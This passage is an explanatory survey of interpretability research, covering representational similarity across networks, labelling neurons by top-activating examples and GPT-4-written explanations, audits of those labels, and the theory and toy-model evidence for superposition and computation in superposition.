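Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each happens 10% of the time, chance alone would have them occur together 1% of the time. If they actually do so 5% of the time, the ratio is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. A photograph and a sentence can be two views of the same event, so an image model and a language model could in principle learn the same vectors. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that when researchers look for such agreement, they usually ignore differences such as shifts, scaling and rotation, because these leave the relationships between the vectors intact.

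Researchers test whether two networks' representations agree by giving both networks the same inputs and comparing how they arrange them. One method lists each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. If four do, the overlap is 0.4, whereas chance would give about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs. Other methods compare the whole arrangement. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' full tables of similarities between inputs, and Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of vectors remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

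*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can rise just because networks get larger. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the similarity tables of two wide networks can look alike even if the networks have nothing in common. Depth can also raise the scores when researchers report the best match between any two layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

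Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer matched between networks, then measuring the scores that arose by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared after this correction, and only the neighbour-based measures still rose clearly with model size. The networks placed the same inputs close together, but not at consistent distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

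Some papers also object to the idea that networks converge to a common target. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the target is. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations alone can't determine what a representation means. For example, a pattern of activations that occurs for horses, and for cows seen in the dark, might represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Two networks could also group their inputs the same way but use the groups differently.

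Networks with a similar geometry can use different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes experiments in which Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition. The networks arranged the numbers in circles but added them by one of two methods, which the researchers named "Clock" and "Pizza".

### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the belief that internal representations improve as models get larger, and cite Huh and colleagues as one source of it. They argue that good outputs can hide two defects. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

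Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. In the first, a single internal value controls the width of both eyes. The second has a separate value for each eye, and the left eye's value also changes the colour of the background. The pictures are identical, but trying to widen the eyes would work in the first network and spoil the picture in the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

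The modular-addition network is a milder case. It answered the training pairs correctly both when it had only memorised them and when it used the circular code, but its answers to the test pairs differed. When two networks draw exactly the same picture, no test input can tell them apart, so distinguishing them requires changing something inside them.

Similarity scores are limited evidence in this dispute because they measure how two networks arrange a set of inputs, not what happens when someone alters the activations. Two networks could place the same inputs close together and still have fractured representations. A more direct test would be to change matching features in two language models and see whether their outputs change in the same way.

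## Reading a neuron by what makes it fire

Comparisons between networks treat each layer as a whole and don't show what any particular neuron does. The oldest way to find out is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look for something the top ones share. Researchers call the highest-ranked inputs top-activating examples or dataset examples. If the 20 photographs with the highest activations all contain dogs, they label the neuron "dog".

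Another method, feature visualisation, creates an input instead of searching for one. It usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Backpropagation computes the derivatives that guide each step, as in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. If a first-layer ReLU neuron is already active, the derivative of its activation with respect to each pixel is the weight on that pixel, so each step adds a small multiple of the neuron's weights to the image.

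If every dog in a photo collection stands on grass, the top examples can't show whether the neuron detects dogs or grass. A synthetic image may show which, but it may also look unlike anything the network would receive in practice. Feature visualisation is harder to apply to text, because a token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Studies of language models therefore rely mostly on real examples.

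### Early successes

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each hidden unit of an image-recognition network, they looked for the label that best matched the image regions where the unit was strongly active. The labels were fixed in advance, so a unit that detected something not among them could at best get the nearest one.

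They also asked whether the units were easier to label than random weighted combinations of units. If a layer's own axes had no special status, both should be equally easy to label. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes, which fits the idea of a privileged basis.

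The best-known early example from text is the sentiment neuron. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in sequence, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had given the network any ratings. When the researchers fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews, which showed that it used the information in the unit to generate text.

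Some neurons respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. Neuroscientists reported in 2005 that a neuron in the human brain responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Neuron 244 in CLIP's second-to-last layer responds to photos of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in the older network InceptionV1 responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones.

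OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that most of the neurons studied in CLIP were easy to interpret using only top examples and feature visualisation. The researchers also used one label to predict a mistake. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and by forcing it to fire, they made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. But they never found a neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP could often recognise photos taken there. They suspected that this information lay in a direction or some more complicated pattern. So even a complete set of neuron labels could leave out things the network can recognise.

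### Descriptions written by a language model

Labelling neurons by hand is slow. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, has 307,200 of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4, a much larger model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps for each neuron:

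1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and select the 20 with the highest activations. Show GPT-4 these texts and the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
2. Give only the explanation to a second model, the simulator (also GPT-4), and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of an evaluation text.
3. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

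The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of the resulting explanations: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here i runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score near 0 means that the explanation is useless for predicting them. Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the evaluation text contains these six tokens:

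| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 8 |
| Friday | 6 | 8 |
| weekend | 4 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.88, which would count as a very good score, although the explanation misses one of the three tokens that activate the neuron.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which measures the explanation's consequences for GPT-2's output. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compares the resulting predictions with those of the intact model:

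ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D is the average difference between the altered and the original predictions. In the denominator, the neuron's activation is fixed at its mean. The score is 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team used it only on a limited scale, found the correlation was a reasonable substitute, and relied mostly on that.

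OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored badly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Cammarata, who started the project, later wrote that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure, which would be roughly 5,200 neurons.

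A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. GPT-4 clearly caused some of the low scores, because scores improved when it had to come up with possible counterexamples and revise its explanation. But language models can often find a simple description when there is one. Atkinson and Feucht summarise a test of a similar method, called SASC, on artificial functions of text whose correct descriptions were known. SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers restricted the texts it could search or added a lot of noise. The texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task easier.

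### An audit of the best descriptions

Even a high score turned out to be weak evidence that an explanation was right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them.

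On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that made the neuron fire. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta". Explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did no better in the audit, but all 300 in the sample had been chosen for high scores, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

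Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the choice of evaluation texts. The score came from ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the explanation correctly predicts that the neuron fires on them. The error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time despite being wrong about one of the two years.

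The audit counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from activations too weak to matter.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons did what their labels implied. In one example, GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that single neurons had this kind of effect. This test is hard to pass because a model could spread the year over many neurons, so that changing one would barely affect the answer.

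Huang and colleagues also found evidence that information was spread across neurons. They trained probes to recognise a described concept from neuron activations. With one neuron, a probe scored 0.60 (where 1 is perfect) if the neuron's explanation matched the concept, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, the advantage almost disappeared (0.73 against 0.69).

### What the strongest examples hide

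Twenty texts out of 50,000 are 0.04% of the sample. A neuron can look consistent in those texts and still respond to many other things at half the strength. Cammarata noticed a related problem in CLIP, where he labelled more than 1,500 images to see what some neurons responded to at different strengths. Certain neurons responded to different things at medium activations than at strong ones.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, designed an evaluation to avoid this trap. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single block and 512 ReLU neurons. They divided the range between zero and each neuron's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers then graded neurons and features from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. He first had to form a hypothesis, and then gave points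 for the following:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 0–3 |
| Agreement with the tokens that activate the unit | 0–5 |
| Agreement with the output tokens it promotes | 0–3 |
| Specificity of the hypothesis | 0–3 |

The median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, which meant that the grader couldn't form any hypothesis. The median autoencoder feature scored 12.

The grading was blind, and the gap is too large for small differences in judgement to explain. But the study covered only 162 neurons and features, one person did the grading, and the model was a tiny one-block transformer. Its neurons may well be harder to read than those of a deep model, because no earlier neurons process their inputs.

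Other researchers got very different figures with other tests. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary MLP layers. A new activation function, SoLU, raised this to 60%, though possibly by making other features harder to find.

| Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Top examples and feature visualisation | Most neurons easy to interpret |
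| Language models in the SoLU work | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of ordinary neurons |
| GPT-2 XL | Team's most generous measure, according to Cammarata | About 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | Correlation of at least 0.8 | About 0.6% |
| One-block transformer | Rubric applied to the whole range | Median of 0 out of 14 |

Both the network and the test change from row to row, so we can't tell from the table how much of the decline comes from stricter standards. The table does show that "the share of interpretable neurons" has no meaning unless we specify the test.

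### When the description depends on the dataset

Top examples also depend on which texts a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran four collections of sentences through Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date, such as one about an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people pulling things out of bags and pockets. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have confidently labeled the neuron.

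This was typical. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. Sentences can be pictured as points on a map, with the Quora questions in the north, the Wikipedia sentences in the south, and the neuron measuring how far east each one lies. The easternmost Quora questions are close together, so they are probably about similar things, and the same is true of the easternmost Wikipedia sentences. But the two groups are far apart and may have nothing in common. Each group's pattern reflects the region its sentences lie in, and the neuron may encode neither pattern. In BERT, the four collections did occupy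 distinct regions, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy.

The annotators' tendency to see patterns also contributed, and some found far more patterns than others did. Some real structure, however, didn't show up in the top examples. In any one collection, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs had a word that became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this consistently in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

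The "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a special marker at the start of each sentence. They are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to neurons in an MLP layer. Such coordinates are not a privileged basis, so random directions in the same space unsurprisingly produced patterns just as often (82% of the sets). The study gives strong reason to be wary of searching only one dataset, but it is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

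### Neurons that prepare the next word

A language model's neurons can react only to the text so far, but their meaning isn't always apparent from it. The model has to predict what comes next, and sometimes the only thing a neuron's triggers have in common is the word likely to follow them. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. Its top examples would look the same in both cases, and the 2023 method did not examine a neuron's effects.

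Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of those cases, it turned out to be detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool that had flagged the unrelated responses used only the preceding text. He writes that when his team studies such responses in depth, they almost always find a similar explanation.

The neuron in Llama that promotes "John" shows a related problem. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of what activates it does not mention "John". Without that word, a prompt about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels seem unrelated.

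This trap can't explain all the poor results. Bricken and colleagues' grader saw which output tokens each neuron promoted and could use them to form a hypothesis, yet the median neuron still scored 0. In a separate test, Anthropic's model Claude used a neuron's description to judge whether the neuron would promote a given token. The descriptions came partly from examples of the neuron's output, so the model had not looked only at preceding text. Claude was right 58% of the time for neurons, where guessing would give 50%, and 74% of the time for the autoencoder's features.

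### Why researchers turned away from neurons

By the end of 2023, many researchers had concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Shone and Dunlap trace this to three observations: neurons responded to unrelated inputs, representations appeared to change from layer to layer, and facts appeared to be spread over many neurons. As an example of the first, InceptionV1 had a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the low scores in GPT-2 XL and the changing patterns in BERT seemed to confirm that such neurons were common.

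There was also evidence that some directions in a layer's activations are easier to read than neurons. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit its explanation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. This comparison favours the directions, because the procedure optimised them for high scores but left the neurons unchanged. A direction can also be readable without being one that the network uses.

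Sparse autoencoders then made it possible to find thousands of such directions at once. Bricken and colleagues argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and the medians of 0 and 12 seemed to support this. Huang and colleagues also suspected that the important structure was distributed over many neurons. Researchers therefore built most new tools on learned features and directions. The case against neurons was based largely on older or very small models and on descriptions of what activates a neuron. Tigges and colleagues reexamined it in 2026 with descriptions that also cover a neuron's effects.

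## Why one neuron responds to several things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For several years, the leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share them.

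Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If superposition is the cause, and a network has packed a million features into 10,000 neurons, no set of labels for single neurons can separate them, and researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder. If the mixture has another cause, better labels or a better-trained network may be enough.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, defines superposition by two conditions. The features' directions must overlap (they are not all perpendicular), and a single decoder, which can be any function that estimates the features from the activation vector, must still be able to recover each feature's value with little error. Neither condition involves individual neurons, so polysemantic neurons alone can't establish superposition.

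### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a network has only one number, h, in which to store two features, f1 and f2. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network can give them opposite signs:

h = f1 − f2

A later layer can then recover f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). The last column of the table shows how often each case occurs if the features are independent and each is present 5% of the time.

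| f1 | f2 | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.75% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4.75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |

Only the last row is wrong. When both features are present, they cancel, and the decoder outputs 0 for both. This happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. A network that stored only f1 and always output 0 for f2 would be wrong about f2 on 5% of inputs.

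If each feature is present with probability p, the average squared error is 2p² when features share a neuron and p when the neuron stores only one. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below ½, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer. The error is 10 times smaller at p = 0.05 (0.005 against 0.05) and 500 times smaller at p = 0.001.

The decoder needs the ReLU to recover f1 well. A decoder that can only multiply h by a constant and add another explains at most half the variance of f1, however rare the features are, because half the variation in h comes from f2. The ReLU decoder explains about 95% at p = 0.05. Someone using a linear probe could therefore conclude that a network stores a feature badly when its later layers can recover it well.

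A gated neuron could use this code because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Someone who counts the two signs separately, as Cammarata does, would find one feature for each sign and consider the neuron clean.

### Five features in a plane

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can represent five features in them by spacing the features' directions 72 degrees apart, so that they point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

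| Feature | Direction | Overlap with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| B | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 |
| C | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 |
| D | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 |
| E | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 |

The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which for directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. This overlap is also the false signal that one feature produces when a later layer reads the other. If only A is present, reading along all five directions gives the numbers in the last column. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, but B and E still appear to be present, each at a strength of 0.31.

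A negative bias can remove these as well. If the network makes every direction about 20% longer, the readings for A, B and E become 1.45, 0.45 and 0.45, and subtracting 0.45 leaves 1, 0 and 0. But weak features shrink, so A at half strength gives about 0.28 instead of 0.5.

Inputs that contain more than one feature are a more serious problem. If A and C are both present, each cancels most of the other, and without the bias each reads as only 0.19. B lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, so it reads as 0.62 although it is absent. But if each feature is present 5% of the time, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more of the five.

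The first coordinate responds to all five features and the second to four of them. If these coordinates were neurons, both would be polysemantic, and no rotation could give every feature its own axis.

Some overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the sum of all squared overlaps, counting each pair twice. The pentagon reaches this minimum, which is 7.5. In a large space, the bound allows each overlap to be tiny. The 458,752 output vectors of the 8B Llama model share a stream of 4,096 dimensions, and their typical overlap could be as small as 0.016. If 100 features were active at once and their overlaps had random signs, the total false signal would typically be about 0.16. Many features can therefore share a high-dimensional space with little interference, as long as only a small fraction of them are active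 at the same time.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training actually finds such arrangements. They used artificial data so that they would know the true features. Each feature xᵢ was 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model had to compress n features into m numbers and reconstruct them:

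h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight table W is the direction of feature i. The transposed table Wᵀ reads the hidden vector along the same directions, and b contains the biases. The loss was

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over the inputs, where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the final ReLU, a model with five dimensions learned the five most important of 20 features and did not store the rest, however rarely the features appeared. With the ReLU, the model did the same when the features were always present. As the features became rarer, it began to store more of them, at first as pairs in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and eventually the most important ones did too.

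Sparsity determines which errors are common. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. On those inputs, ReLU removes the false signals caused by negative overlap, and a small negative bias removes those caused by weak positive overlap. Errors that occur only when two features are present together become too rare to outweigh the benefit of storing more features.

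Elhage and colleagues trained models that had one dimension in which to represent two features. They varied how often the features were present and how important the second was, from a tenth of the first's importance to ten times as much. Each model either left out the second feature, stored it in superposition, or used the dimension for it alone, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly and found similar boundaries. They called the transitions phase changes, by analogy with water freezing.

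Larger models had more phases. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. For a feature whose direction has length 1, this fraction is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of its squared overlaps with the other features' directions. It is 1/(1 + 1) = ½ for a feature in an opposite pair and 1/(1 + 1.5) = ⅖ for one in a pentagon. The trained features clustered at these values and a few others, such as ⅔ for triangles and ¾ for tetrahedra. Sharing dimensions also made the models in these experiments more vulnerable. As superposition formed, small input changes designed to cause errors became more than three times as harmful.

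Which features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. When there was room, the models kept features that usually co-occur perpendicular. Otherwise, they placed those features close together or merged them into an average. The models tended to give opposite directions to features that never co-occur. A cat's face and the front of a car rarely dominate the same photograph, so combining them would cause little error.

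Like the residual stream, the hidden vector in this model has no privileged basis, so the results don't directly concern neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. In networks with ten features and five neurons, many neurons represented a single feature, and others became polysemantic as the features became rarer. Both kinds could occur in the same network. But the task didn't require a hidden ReLU, and the model bypassed it where possible, for example through biases that kept the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing.

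Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They suspected that the geometric shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model, and they had no general theory for features that differ in frequency and importance, as features in real data almost certainly do. The experiment also assumes that data is made up of separate, rare features. It shows that superposition is a good solution under that assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for text or photographs.

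There is some indirect evidence from language models. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if interference causes most of the loss, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as models get wider. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of open language models fell roughly as m to the power −0.91. This is close to the predicted exponent of −1, but Shi and colleagues point out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism.

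### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

The simplest alternative to superposition is rotation, where the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a later layer can read each one without error even when both are present. This isn't superposition, because the features don't outnumber the dimensions.

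No axis in the residual stream has a special status, so we should expect individual axes to mix features. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function encourages features to align with neurons, but some calculations work against this alignment. For example, a network of simple neurons can multiply two quantities by squaring their sum and their difference and subtracting the results, as in the formula for g·u. This method requires the neurons that compute the squares to respond to both quantities.

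A feature can also be curved. The toy model gives each feature its own direction and represents the feature's strength as distance along it. But in language models the days of the week lie in a ring, according to work by Engels and colleagues cited in Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). If the seven days were evenly spaced, a neuron aligned with Monday's direction would respond with 1 to Monday, 0.62 to Sunday and Tuesday, and negatively to the other four.

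One could describe this ring as seven features in superposition in two dimensions, or as a single two-dimensional feature, the position in the week. The second description fits better if the days are in calendar order. In the toy model's pentagon, the five features are interchangeable, so their order is arbitrary and overlap only causes interference. In the ring of days, the overlap between Monday and Tuesday is useful because adjacent days have something in common. Shi and colleagues note that toy models with correlated features also form rings and clusters, so overlap can be part of the information the network stores.

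Hewitt's own experiment is a stronger challenge to the idea that each direction has one meaning. He trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length. If the direction stood for one feature, a longer vector should only have produced more of the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards a third, unrelated task. He optimised the vectors to have these effects, so the experiment shows that a model can treat one direction in several ways, but not that its own features normally work like this.

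A neuron may also respond to several things because it is part of a compositional code. For example, three on-off neurons can represent eight people numbered from 0 to 7 in binary. The neuron for the last digit is on for people 1, 3, 5 and 7, who may have nothing else in common. The only features in this code are the three digits, and each has its own neuron. The neurons seem to mix unrelated things only if we expect each one to stand for a person. Similarly, the neurons of the modular-addition network seemed to respond to random pairs of numbers until Nanda and colleagues discovered the circle.

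Finally, neurons can become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of small networks in which some neurons represented several features, even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In gradient descent, a neuron learns from the inputs that already activate it, so if its random starting weights make it respond to two features, training can strengthen both responses. Noise or a penalty on activations can then keep the neuron responding to both.

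If features were assigned to neurons at random, they would often share a neuron by accident. With 100 features and 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would get two or more features. With 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would still share one. These pairs would change with a different random start, whereas having fewer dimensions than features forces some features to share every time.

All these causes can produce the same list of top-activating examples. To demonstrate superposition in the strong sense, researchers would have to show that a decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. This is straightforward in a toy model, where the features are known in advance, but in a language model researchers first have to find the features.

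### Storing features and computing with them

The two-feature and five-feature examples only involve storing and retrieving information. Neurons also have to compute new features from old ones, such as whether two conditions hold at once. If a layer computes more of these new features than it has neurons, researchers call this computation in superposition.

One neuron can help compute several such functions. In the exclusive-or network, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is active only when both inputs are on. A neuron connected to inputs 1, 4 and 7 with the same bias is active when any two of them are on, so it helps compute three functions, one for each pair. A construction by Hänni and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, connects every neuron to a random set of inputs. A later layer detects whether inputs 1 and 4 are both on by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both.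 Other pairs of inputs also activate some of those neurons, but the resulting error is small when few inputs are on.

A layer can store many more features than it can compute. The number it can store may grow exponentially with its width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that, for certain broad families of functions, the number a network with a fixed number of layers can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width. The weights have to specify which functions to compute, and a layer of width m has only about m² weights. This limit still allows a network to compute more functions than it has neurons, but the proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a network.

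Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers store features in superposition in the residual stream but don't compute in superposition in their neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need for compression. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise.
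- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- A method called VPD, which breaks a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The sizes of the 8B Llama model support her second reason. A single MLP layer has only 3.5 neurons for each coordinate of the stream, but the whole model has 112, so the stream is the bottleneck. Only the fourth reason rests on a direct measurement, and that measurement depends on VPD finding all the components that matter.

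Sharing the stream seems to cause problems for interpretation even when the features are known. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features can appear strongly connected just because their directions in the stream overlap. An earlier study, also from Anthropic, found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone reading the model's weights could mistake these connections for part of its algorithm.

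The evidence for computation in superposition comes mostly from small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input. Calculating |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per input, but when the inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons between inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues reported a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions, the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the others would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, although Braun and colleagues already suspected that it might not be a standard case of computation in superposition.

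Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's design. Each input had a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions were only nearly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked through the residual connection into the outputs for the others. As a result, the neurons' actual task was to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the table M describes the leaks.

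When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that had learned with the leaks also lost it as soon as it was trained further without them. The loss was lowest when the entries of M were typically about 0.03 in size, which is also the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The neurons' weights were concentrated on the 50 strongest patterns in M. Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully explain how the leaks lower the loss, but the results leave little doubt that the network depended on the leaks.

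The setup did produce computation in superposition after a different change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leaks and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, one error of 1 adds 1 to the loss and 100 errors of 0.2 add 4, so it is better to get one output completely wrong. With the fourth power, the same errors add 1 and 0.16, so it is better to spread the error.

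The network computed half the functions and ignored the rest with the squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto a second input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second input, which shows that the set of active neurons identified the input.

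Training can therefore find computation in superposition, which makes every neuron in this network polysemantic. But the outputs were systematically too small, by about a fifth on average, and the network had only one hidden layer, so errors could not build up across layers. Linsefors's argument is about models with many layers, where noise from one layer enters the next. Language models are also trained on a different loss from these two, the logarithm of a probability, and these experiments don't show which solution that would favour.

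### The image model re-examined

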